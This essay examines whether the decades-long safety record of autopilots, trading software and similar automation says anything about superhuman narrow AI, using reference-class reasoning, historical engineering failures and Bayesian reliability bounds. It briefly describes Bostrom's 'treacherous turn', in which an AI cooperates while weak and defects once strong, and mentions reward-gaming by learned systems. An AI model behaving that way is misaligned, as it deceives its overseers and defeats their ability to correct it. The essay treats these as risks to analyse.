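# Does the safety record of past automation apply to superhuman narrow AI?

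## The argument from the record of past automation

Narrow AI systems are computer systems for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, steering an aircraft or buying and selling shares. Many of them act without a person approving each action. Autopilots have worked this way for about a century, and trading programs and computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) since at least the 1980s. Engineers can now also train narrow systems that beat the best human experts, and companies and governments have to decide how much freedom to give them. One common argument for not worrying much about this is historical:

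1. Many narrow autonomous systems have run for decades.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. Superhuman narrow systems are also narrow and autonomous, so they belong in the same class.
4. Therefore superhuman narrow systems will probably not cause a catastrophe.

Premise 3 is the one in dispute, and it has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that superhuman narrow autonomous systems are narrow and autonomous, as past automation was, which is true by definition. The conclusion depends on the strong reading, that the new systems also share whatever kept the old ones from causing a catastrophe. A garden pond and a reservoir both hold water behind a bank, but decades without a pond flooding a town are poor evidence that a dam is safe.

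### The words in the premises

The record of a class of systems is its observed history of operation and failure. To argue from a record is to use the frequency of an outcome in past cases to estimate its probability in a new case. The past cases chosen for the estimate are the reference class. Insurers, for example, set a new driver's premium from the claims of other drivers of the same age. A reference-class shift is a change in the systems or their setting that makes the old frequency a poor guide, as when an insurer uses claims from horse carriages to set premiums for the first motor cars. To justify using the carriage record, the insurer would need bridging evidence, such as crash tests on the car or a demonstration that cars and carriages share the features that determine how often they crash.

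Catastrophe means harm too large for existing institutions to absorb and repair. Premise 2 is plausible only because this threshold is high. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software overrode the pilots, killing 346 people according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025). Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. In May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, blame trading software for what they call a trillion-dollar crash, but the stock exchanges still opened the next morning. Past automation has therefore done harm, but premise 2 does not require it to have been harmless.

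The term "narrow AI" can be read very broadly. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that, on the most extreme interpretation, it covers any software with an "if statement". A class that broad has a long safety record, but most of it comes from software such as payroll programs and lift controllers.

"Autonomous" also has a broad and a strict sense. In the broad sense, it covers any system that acts without human approval of each action. *Reducing Human and AI Risk in Autonomous Systems*, from ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, distinguishes automatic, intelligent and autonomous systems. An automatic system, like an automatic rifle, performs a predetermined action when triggered. An intelligent one responds differently to different stimuli, like a car's automatic transmission, which reads several sensors before it changes gear. Only a system that operates "without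 predetermination or intervention" counts as autonomous. By that standard, an early autopilot that holds the wings level is more like the transmission than like a robot that plans its own route. Someone who uses the broad sense in premise 1 and has the strict sense in mind in premise 3 is talking about different kinds of system in the two premises.

The record of past automation already includes superhuman systems, meaning systems better than the best human experts at their task. A pocket calculator is one. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, pointed out that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computer-science magazine, describes the expertise of AI systems as tending to be very high in very narrow areas and absent elsewhere. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess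 champion in 1997, could only play chess. Superhuman skill therefore cannot by itself put a system outside the class that the record covers, which supports the historical argument.

A pocket calculator follows rules its engineers wrote and does not learn. A learned optimizer gets its behaviour from training toward a score, and it selects actions that score well. Its engineers choose the score and the training procedure, then find out what behaviour these produce. Many of the newest superhuman systems are learned optimizers, unlike most of the old autopilots and worms.

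### Where the argument matters

The argument matters in practice when a rule treats narrowness as a reason for leniency. Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes such rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger is most acute in systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would prohibit systems that have all three at or above top human level until developers can show that they are safe and controllable. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable, meaning liable for harm without proof of fault.

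Developers of systems that lack one of the three properties can claim a safe harbor. A regulatory safe harbor is ordinarily a category that a rule treats as acceptable without case-by-case proof of safety. Under Aguirre's version, however, the developer must prepare a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and get it approved by an accredited agency or auditor, unless the claim rests on low computing power alone. Developers who qualify return to normal fault-based liability.

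Aguirre writes that even systems with only two of the three properties carry "higher risk" and will take major efforts to manage. His examples of the least problematic systems include an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, which is capable but narrow and "very controllable". He regards tools as not inherently unsafe, rather than as inherently safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

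Neither of his two mild examples is the case in dispute. The bidding bot acts in the world without much skill, and AlphaGo has great skill but acts only on a board. The historical argument is supposed to cover a system with the bot's freedom and AlphaGo's ability. Aguirre's own appendix places such a system fairly clearly. He lists financial trading bots and self-driving vehicles as strong in autonomy, and he counts a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at its best tasks. An expert-level trading bot is therefore strong in two properties, and he would regulate it accordingly:

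| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| One property | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| Three properties | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus features such as a non-removable kill switch |

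So the same trading bot could escape strict liability because it is narrow and still need registration, a safety case and an audit. Under this policy, being narrow is not enough to show that a system is safe.

Two of Aguirre's footnotes weaken the lenient reading further. He suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because of what people could do with it. He also warns that pushing capability very hard along one of the three axes tends to raise it along the others. If he is right, a designer trying to build an extremely capable narrow system may not end up with a narrow one. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a reply on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that some tasks only sound narrow. Its example is conversation, which a chatbot can't do well without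 a general understanding of people and the world that chess engines never needed.

A passage in Aguirre's essay also favours premise 3. He observes that no human could predict a top chess program's moves, but that its scope is predictable because it generally won't do anything except play chess. He then offers another way to define narrow AI, as AI that resembles conventional software in its predictability and range of operation. Under this definition, the new narrow systems resemble the old software automatically. But then nobody can tell that a particular superhuman trading system is narrow just from the task it was built for. Someone has to examine what it can actually do, and the argument would depend on that examination rather than on the record of older programs.

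### A safety trend that misleads

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote the best-known warning against trusting a good record. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a few decades of steadily improving automation in which AI systems come to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires at innocent civilians. Investigators trace these mishaps to errors of judgment by the machines, and engineers respond by building smarter ones. Cars then crash less often and military robots cause less collateral damage. The public concludes from data, rather than armchair speculation, that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

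Then a research group builds a general AI. It behaves well in a closed test environment, and better as its intelligence rises. Anyone who still objects has to contend with a history of failed alarms and a clear statistical trend. The researchers release the system, and the result is doom. Bostrom's point is that extra intelligence can make a weak system safer and a strong one more dangerous, with a pivot somewhere in between. (His main mechanism is the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.)

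This thought experiment cannot show that such a pivot exists, but it does show that the earlier data would look the same whether or not one was coming. That is a serious problem for extending the trend indefinitely.

But the story ends with general AI. Every system in its first half is narrow, and among those systems, smarter cars are consistently safer. A defender of premise 3 could cite that half as support. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also place the change at the move beyond narrow AI. They expect failures to become more frequent and severe as systems become more capable, but they rate safety failures in narrow AI as "moderate", comparable to those in ordinary cybersecurity, and reserve the single unrecoverable failure for superintelligence. Aguirre's prohibition also applies only to systems that combine generality with the other two properties. All of them leave largely open whether a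 similar change can occur between one narrow system and another.

A few people have suggested that superhuman narrow AI can be dangerous. In *superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter sees "tremendous risk" in an AI that can beat the world only at finance or only at war. The commenter argues that such a system would work inside a hedge fund or a national military, where its actions would look legitimate, and people might not manage to stop it in time. The commenter offers no evidence for this conjecture, but it does concern AI that is both narrow and superhuman.

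Another worry, which does not depend on generality, is that a low frequency of past failures does not show how large the next one will be. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a rock climber whose chalk helps her climb higher, so that she falls from a greater height when she eventually falls. Similarly, if a system keeps gaining power for as long as it avoids failure, precautions that postpone the first failure also make that failure worse. This argument assumes that the system's power does keep growing and that it eventually fails, and one can doubt both. Still, operators do extend the reach of systems that have behaved well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI systems that increasingly control critical infrastructure and financial markets, where the assumptions of traditional software no longer hold. But it also expects standard engineering practices such as staged deployment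 to reduce accidents significantly.

### Four features that might break the link

A critic of premise 3 has to name a relevant difference between past automation and superhuman narrow AI. Being new is not enough, since every system is new in some respect. There are four main candidates for such a difference.

Open-ended search means choosing among possible actions or plans that the designers did not list and could not inspect. For example, a child who is rewarded for a clear bedroom floor may push everything under the bed because that earns the reward, although the parents never listed it as an option.

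Adaptivity means changing behaviour in response to experience or opposition after the system has passed its tests. A spam filter that updates itself whenever a user marks a message as junk changes slightly each week, so last year's test results were measured on an earlier version of the filter.

Speed here means acting before a person can notice and step in. An airbag inflates before the driver has registered the crash, and people accept this because the airbag has only one action, which engineers have tested thoroughly. Speed removes the chance for a person to correct a system's errors, so how bad that is depends on what errors the system would make.

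Strategic competence means choosing actions by predicting how other agents, including the system's own operators, will respond. Drivers who brake for a speed camera and accelerate after it have a little of this competence. Anyone who judged their driving by the camera's records would be wrong, and more records from the same camera wouldn't correct the mistake.

A system can have one of these features without the others. An airbag is fast but has none of the others, and a spam filter can adapt for years without predicting anyone's reaction to it. Some old systems already had one or two of these features; trading programs, for example, were fast. Calling modern systems "different in kind" is therefore too coarse. The record covers, to some extent, the features that old systems also had, but it may not cover those they lacked.

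### No evidence of safety is not evidence of danger

That the safety record of past automation is no evidence that the new systems are safe does not imply that they are dangerous, though people in this debate tend to conflate the two claims. Suppose someone who has picked and eaten chanterelles for twenty years finds a mushroom she does not recognise. Her experience tells her almost nothing about whether it is safe. But most unfamiliar mushrooms would not kill her, and the sensible response is to identify this one rather than assume it is poisonous.

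Likewise, a person who rejects premise 3 loses one reason for expecting no catastrophe, but she may still think a catastrophe is unlikely for other reasons. For instance, she may regard AI as a normal technology to which institutions will adapt.

The claim that superhuman narrow AI is dangerous needs its own argument. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough for disaster, and its leading example is a biological model used by a malicious expert. If this is right, a narrow system is not necessarily safe. But the example depends on a person who intends harm, so the safety record of autopilots does little to support or undermine it. The example likewise has little effect on the historical argument about autonomous systems.

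The opposing side can also argue from history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong with past cases where a similar pattern caused serious harm. This argument also needs evidence that the past cases resemble superhuman AI in the relevant ways. Critics who dismiss autopilots as too unlike a superhuman system, but cite an old disaster, must explain what that disaster has in common with such a system. A catalogue of harms is also weaker evidence because it omits the occasions when the same pattern did no damage, whereas the record of automation at least includes the uneventful flights.

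If premise 3 fails, the developer of a superhuman narrow system still needs to estimate the risk. It is reasonable to apply Aguirre's standard for autonomous systems, which is that a guarantee should give a probability for the event and a reason to believe that number. The historical argument was meant to supply both with little effort. Without it, the developer has to get them from tests of the system itself, hard limits on what it can do, or mathematical proof, which Aguirre says is so far feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

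## What makes a past record relevant to a new system

Anyone who argues from a record first has to decide which past cases to count. With a new system, several choices usually look reasonable, and they lead to different probabilities. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### One system in many classes

The logician John Venn gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He supposed, with invented numbers, that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statements can be true. John Smith is English, has tuberculosis and wants to know whether to go. He has a 90% chance of getting worse based on the figure for English people, but a 90% chance of getting better based on the figure for people with tuberculosis. Each of his countless other properties puts him in another class.

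In *The Theory of Probability*, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. By this rule, Smith should look for English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, which is good advice if somebody has recorded how they fared. But each added detail shrinks the sample, and a complete description of Smith fits only Smith, whose future is unknown. If nobody has recorded how English patients fared in Madeira, the rule can't help him choose between his two original classes, because neither lies inside the other.

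The same thing happens with a learned trading agent. Suppose an investment fund trains a program by letting it trade in a simulated market and rewarding it for profit. The fund then gives it a real account, and it does better than any human trader. There are at least four classes to put it in:

- **Trading software.** This class has decades of operation behind it, with some expensive crashes that markets absorbed.
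- **Automation.** This record is enormous and mostly uneventful, but lifts and thermostats make up much of it.
- **Reinforcement learners**, meaning systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. Their record is shorter, and much of it comes from games and simulators. They have often found ways of scoring that their designers didn't want, in places where that did little harm.
- **Superhuman competitors.** The past cases here are contests in which one side was far better than the other. Losing to a chess engine costs a player nothing but the game, while many animal species did not survive the arrival of humans.

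Under Reichenbach's rule, a regulator should look up the record of learned trading agents that outperform every human. Decades of statistics on such agents don't exist, so the regulator has to use a broader class, and both defenders and critics of premise 3 can claim to follow the rule when they choose one. A defender drops "learned" and "superhuman" and uses trading software, while a critic drops "trading" and uses superhuman competitors.

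The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises for people who treat probability as a degree of belief, as well as for the frequency theory, which defines a probability as a proportion within a class. If a degree of belief only has to be consistent with a person's other beliefs, it needs no class, but it also gives nobody else a reason to act on it. If it has to respect known frequencies, the person must decide which ones. Hájek finds versions of the same problem in the other main interpretations of probability, and thinks the versions of those interpretations that escape it have too little content to guide action. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that what matters is which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's degree of belief.

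Hájek partly solves this by treating every probability as conditional. "The chance of catastrophe, given that this is trading software" and "the chance of catastrophe, given that this is a superhuman competitor" are then separate quantities, which can differ without contradicting each other, as Venn's two statistics can. But Hájek concedes that someone making a decision still needs to know which one to act on.

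*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone predicts many cases at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million drivers can try several ways of grouping them and keep the one that best predicts their claims. A regulator deciding whether to allow the first superhuman trading agent has only one case, with no outcomes yet to show which grouping predicts best.

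### How far the estimate moves

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), measured how much the choice matters for a related question. He collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction by 2070. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, the probability came out anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. These are some of his estimates over fifty years:

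| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Extinction rate compatible with no extinctions so far | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Current AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% |
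| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated odds of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% |

The average for new species is more than a thousand times the average for known extinction threats. This difference between the classes is the relevant finding. The percentages themselves concern general AI and extinction, so they don't apply to a narrow trading agent.

The estimate based on current AI systems, the class closest to the historical argument, is one of the low ones and one of the least reliable. Freitas-Groff calls the fit "tenuous and poor", and the geometric mean he lists for the class, 0.139%, cannot be right because it is higher than the maximum.

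Even within one class, the estimate depends on how one counts cases. For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for estimating a rate from a short history. When an event has never happened in *n* cases, the formula gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). Grouping past inventions into seven broad categories gives about 6%, while counting 81 separate inventions gives about 0.6%, even though the history is the same.

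Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but "not all that damning". He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates can still indicate a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his survey, people who anchor on what humans have done to other animals should worry more.

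That last benefit applies to narrow systems as well. It is useful to know that someone's confidence in a trading agent rests entirely on calling it trading software. But judging one class more plausible than another requires a standard of relevance, and Freitas-Groff says he weighted his classes partly by intuition.

### The outside view

The best-known case for relying on past records comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished, and he could think of none that had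 finished in less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

The team had taken what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the inside view, a forecast built from the details of one's own case. Fox's second answer was the outside view, which takes the results of similar cases as a baseline and then adjusts for what is special about the new one. For example, if we know only that a woman lives in New York, our best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If we then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, we should guess higher.

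*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argues that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. There is some evidence that correcting this helps. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that in private-equity investment decisions, a reference class of comparable cases worked better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. Collins reports in *The outside view* that forecasters typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that planners used a database of past projects to help adjust cost estimates for London's Crossrail.

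This should worry critics of premise 3. People who insist that superhuman AI is unlike anything before it may be overlooking relevant history, as people do when they insist that their textbook will take two years. Fox knew the history of similar projects but didn't think of it until Kahneman asked.

But the outside view worked for the textbook because the other teams had faced the same troubles. Kahneman lists divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies, and there was no reason to think his team would have fewer of them. He says the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". He also calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence for the method. So Kahneman's argument supports using past cases once someone has shown they are the right ones, and premise 3 is the claim that autopilots, worms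 and trading programs are the right ones.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use the term "outside view" far too loosely. His list of things he has heard people call the outside view includes trend extrapolation, deference to experts, raw intuition about how rare an event is, and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He objects that the good reputation of reference class forecasting then gives undeserved credibility to the other methods. He also quotes someone who said that, because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases of the thing itself.

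He says he loves reference classes, but wants people to distinguish them from analogies, which can rest on a small sample and weak similarity. The historical argument has the sample size of a reference class, with millions of flights and trades behind it. The two sides disagree about whether past automation resembles superhuman narrow AI more closely than an analogy requires.

### Shared causes

Many philosophers of science would judge similarity by causes. On this view, a past case is relevant to a new one to the extent that the same things produce or prevent the outcome in both.

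In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton (2003) argues that facts about the particular subject, not a universal rule, justify reasoning from observed cases to new ones. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element share a melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, the chemist can conclude very little about other wax from the same form of argument, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton would judge how risky such an argument is by checking the evidence for the fact that supports it.

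Pure samples of bismuth all melt at the same temperature, but different waxes melt at different temperatures. "Narrow autonomous system" looks more like "wax" than "bismuth", because it covers computer worms and autopilots, which have little in common beyond being programs that act without approval. "Software that sends orders to this stock exchange" is a better category to generalize from, at least on some questions, because the exchange can apply the same limits to every order.

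Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) deals with the same problem in biology and social science, where researchers study one population to learn about another. Social scientists often call this problem external validity (Russo 2009, *Comparative process tracing*). In the simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, researchers assume that a result carries over unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this rule lets people extrapolate more freely the less they know about either population, because they can name fewer differences. The historical argument has this flaw when its defenders treat premise 3 as true until somebody refutes it.

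Trying to solve this by learning more about the target leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers extrapolate because they can't study the target fully. To show that the rat is a good model for humans, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how the substance acts in humans, but if they had that knowledge, they wouldn't need the rat. *Models and mechanisms* therefore requires any account of extrapolation to work both when the model and the target differ in causally relevant ways and when information about the target is limited.

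Steel's answer, comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages of the process where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but, as far as experimenters found, not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed it to people, so they compared how the three species process it to see which animal humans resembled. The early steps were similar, but in a later step mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers also found the same type of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat was the better model, and researchers did not have to trace the whole process in a living person to establish this.

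Engineers can similarly divide the trading agent's path to catastrophe into stages: the agent has to choose a harmful strategy, its orders have to go through, people have to fail to stop it in time, and the losses have to exceed what institutions can repair. The later stages may be the same as for older software. An exchange that halts trading after a sharp fall does so whether a person, an old program or a learned agent sent the orders. The first stage is different because training has replaced the programmer's rules. How much this matters depends partly on whether the later safeguards catch the harmful strategies the agent chooses. For example, a halt triggered by a sharp fall won't stop a strategy that causes damage without one.

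The circle is also less of a problem for AI than for toxicology. Toxicologists can't test aflatoxin on human volunteers, but a fund can run its agent in a simulated market thousands of times. The fund still can't let the agent cause a real catastrophe to see how often that happens, so it will need to rely on older cases for evidence about the last stages.

Steel also urges caution because introducing something new can change the system around it. He cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners found that the quicker harvests made it worth renting combine harvesters, and poorer villagers lost wages, as well as the feasts and bonuses landowners had used to keep their loyalty. A forecast based on how the village worked before the project would no longer have applied, because the project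 had changed the village. Similarly, the record of trading programs comes from markets made up of the other traders of their time, and a market full of superhuman agents might respond differently to the same error.

### A test for new features

A record can only cover features that the old systems had to a significant degree, but most of the features they lacked make no difference to safety. Reiss (2017) holds that a difference between two systems is important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. A difference in digestion matters when one extrapolates a poison's effects, and a difference in monetary constitution matters when one extrapolates the effect of money on prices. Finally, as the aflatoxin research illustrates, new evidence can cover an important difference. Put together, these points give a test. A new feature breaks the inference from the old record if all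 of the following are true:

1. The old systems lacked the feature or had it only weakly.
2. The feature changes how harm arises or how people and safeguards stop it.
3. No bridging evidence covers it.

If the feature didn't have to affect harm, a new programming language or a different office building would be enough to throw out a record. The requirement about bridging evidence lets testing connect a new system to an old one, which makes it possible to refute the claim that "AI is different". A feature that fails any one of the conditions gives no reason to discard the record, although another feature might. Even when the inference from the old record to the new system fails, the record may still have some value, since statisticians have ways to discount old evidence instead of discarding it.

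The second condition mentions both the origin of harm and its prevention because either can explain a clean record. A system may rarely make dangerous errors, or something else may keep catching them, and a table of accidents looks the same in both cases.

### Three records that did not carry over

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about forty seconds into its flight, destroying four scientific satellites. Its guidance system included software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4. The inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a calculation that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold only smaller values. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format and the guidance unit shut down. The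 backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The unrecorded condition was Ariane 5's horizontal velocity, which went beyond the range of Ariane 4. The software engineers had considered the risk of overflow and left this number unprotected because it could not get too large on Ariane 4. The higher velocity therefore changed how harm arose. The part of the program that failed served no purpose after Ariane 5 had lifted off, but it remained because Ariane 4 had needed it and the engineers saw no good reason to alter software that worked. They had no bridging evidence, since they had not tested the guidance unit against the Ariane 5 trajectory. The inquiry found that such a test could have exposed the fault.

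The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, differed from earlier models in how it prevented harm. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software from the earlier models. Those models also had hardware interlocks, independent devices that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The company left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly, a software fault could let the machine fire its high-power beam without the parts that should have spread and weakened it.

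The earlier Therac-20 had the same fault. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago traced the fuses that students kept blowing on a Therac-20 to unusual edits at the keyboard. The edits triggered the dangerous software error, but the hardware interlocks stopped it from causing harm. The old machines' record therefore didn't cover the software running without interlocks. Their good record came from the software and the interlocks together, but the company credited it to the software. Its safety analysis left out remaining programming errors, partly on the grounds that the software had already been tested extensively, including through use in the field.

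A past safety record could be misleading in the same way when applied to a superhuman narrow system. If trading programs have been safe largely because people could switch them off, their record is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that acts before anyone can switch it off.

The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had followed several decades of successful practice, during which engineers made decks steadily lighter and more slender. They calculated the steady sideways push of the wind, which the bridge could easily bear. But the deck began to twist, and the twisting changed the airflow so that the deck twisted further. Older bridges had decks heavy or stiff enough to keep such motion small, so their record did not cover how a deck this light and flexible would behave in wind.

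This condition was present but weak in the older bridges, and no single step separated them from the dangerous one. Tacoma Narrows is therefore a better warning than Ariane 5 about gradual progress. Some bridging evidence was also available, and it pointed to a problem. The deck had bounced noticeably from the start, and an engineer at the University of Washington was still studying models of it when the bridge fell.

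The British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued in 1977 that major bridge failures follow a pattern. Their cases included the Dee bridge (1847), the Tay bridge (1879), the Quebec bridge (1907) and Tacoma Narrows. In the early examples of each design, some factor had little effect on strength or stability. As the design succeeded, engineers grew confident and stopped asking why its original assumptions held. They built larger or lighter versions until the minor factor became the main one and caused a collapse.

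Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about thirty years apart, and suggested that this was roughly how long a profession took to forget. With so few cases, the interval could easily be a coincidence. They started from collapses, so their list can't show how often engineers extend a design without trouble. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span in 1931 and is still standing. Its deck was very heavy, so the factor that destroyed Tacoma Narrows stayed minor. Going far beyond past cases is therefore dangerous only if it changes something that earlier safety depended on.

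### A record that did carry over

Regulators used to make airlines wait before flying a new twin-engine airliner far out over the ocean, in case one engine failed and then the other did too before the aircraft reached an airport. An aircraft normally needed a year or more of reliable service before it could fly routes where the nearest diversion airport was up to three hours away on one engine. In May 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 777 for such routes before it had carried any paying passengers.

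The 777's engines were more powerful than any then in airline service, and engine reliability is critical on such routes. The aircraft therefore met the first two conditions of the test, and the case depended on bridging evidence. Boeing reviewed the problems of earlier twin-engine aircraft and showed how the new design addressed them. It also flew a 777 for about a thousand flights under simulated airline conditions, including long stretches on one engine. The old record provided a list of known causes of failure, and the tests checked whether the new aircraft was still vulnerable to them. Airlines have since flown the 777 across oceans for three decades, and the early permission still looks justified.

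The earlier evidence did not cover every cause of lost thrust. In January 2008, a British Airways 777 lost thrust on both engines just before landing at Heathrow and came down short of the runway. Everyone on board survived. Investigators concluded that ice had formed in the fuel system on the long, cold flight from Beijing and restricted the flow to both engines. Nobody had recognised that risk when regulators wrote the certification requirements, so neither the old record nor Boeing's thousand flights was a test of it.

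## How much of an old record can be carried over

The regulators who approved the Boeing 777 for ocean routes had to make a yes-or-no decision. Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar decision whenever a power station replaces its reactor-shutdown system or a carmaker updates a self-driving car. Some of these engineers have worked out how much the old system's record should count towards the new one, and their mathematics also applies to the argument from past automation's safety record to superhuman narrow AI.

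### Existing rules

A manufacturer makes a "proven in use" argument when it claims that a component is safe because it has run for a long time without failing. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts this argument only for an identical system under identical conditions. Other rules accept a looser argument, that a new system is no worse than the existing one. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route to market for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

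Salako, Strigini and Zhao write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021) that one could reasonably call the IEC 61508 condition "too Draconian". A small change can make a system far less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still evidence, though it is weaker and it is hard to work out by how much.

If a fund replaced its old trading programs with a learned agent, the programs' record would not count under the strict rule. It could count under the looser rules if the fund showed that the agent was no worse. But nobody could be certain of that, and the rules don't specify what to do with 95% confidence.

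### A worst-case bound

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and revises it as test results come in. If the system never fails during the tests, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, which the assessor may have chosen because it made the mathematics easy.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only what she can defend, such as 80% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result, which she reports.

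Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to replacements in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a random occasion when it has to act. For a reactor-shutdown system, a demand is a dangerous event in the reactor, and for a trading agent it could be a day of trading.

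Suppose the assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is *p*, and has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse. There are two possibilities:

- With probability *c*, the new system is no worse, so its failure probability is at most *p*.
- With probability 1 − *c*, the new system is worse. The assessor has said nothing about how much worse, so it might fail every time, with a failure probability of 1.

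Weighting the two gives an expected failure probability of at most *cp* + (1 − *c*), which is the same as 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). The bound barely depends on *p* once *p* is small:

| Old system's failure probability | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0595 | 0.0199 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0501 | 0.0101 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0500 | 0.0100 |

If an old system fails once in 10,000 demands and an assessor is 95% confident that its replacement is at least as good, she can claim only that the replacement fails at most about once in 20 demands. If she is 99% confident, the bound is about 1 in 100. Nearly all of the bound comes from the doubt about whether the new system is as good, so a much longer record showing that the old system fails only once in a million demands would lower it by less than 0.0001.

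Trials of the new system help far more. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any trials, the new system's worst-case chance of failing on a demand is 11%. Ten demands without a failure reduce this to about 0.5%, because a system that failed most of the time would almost certainly have failed by then. A thousand reduce it to about 0.1%.

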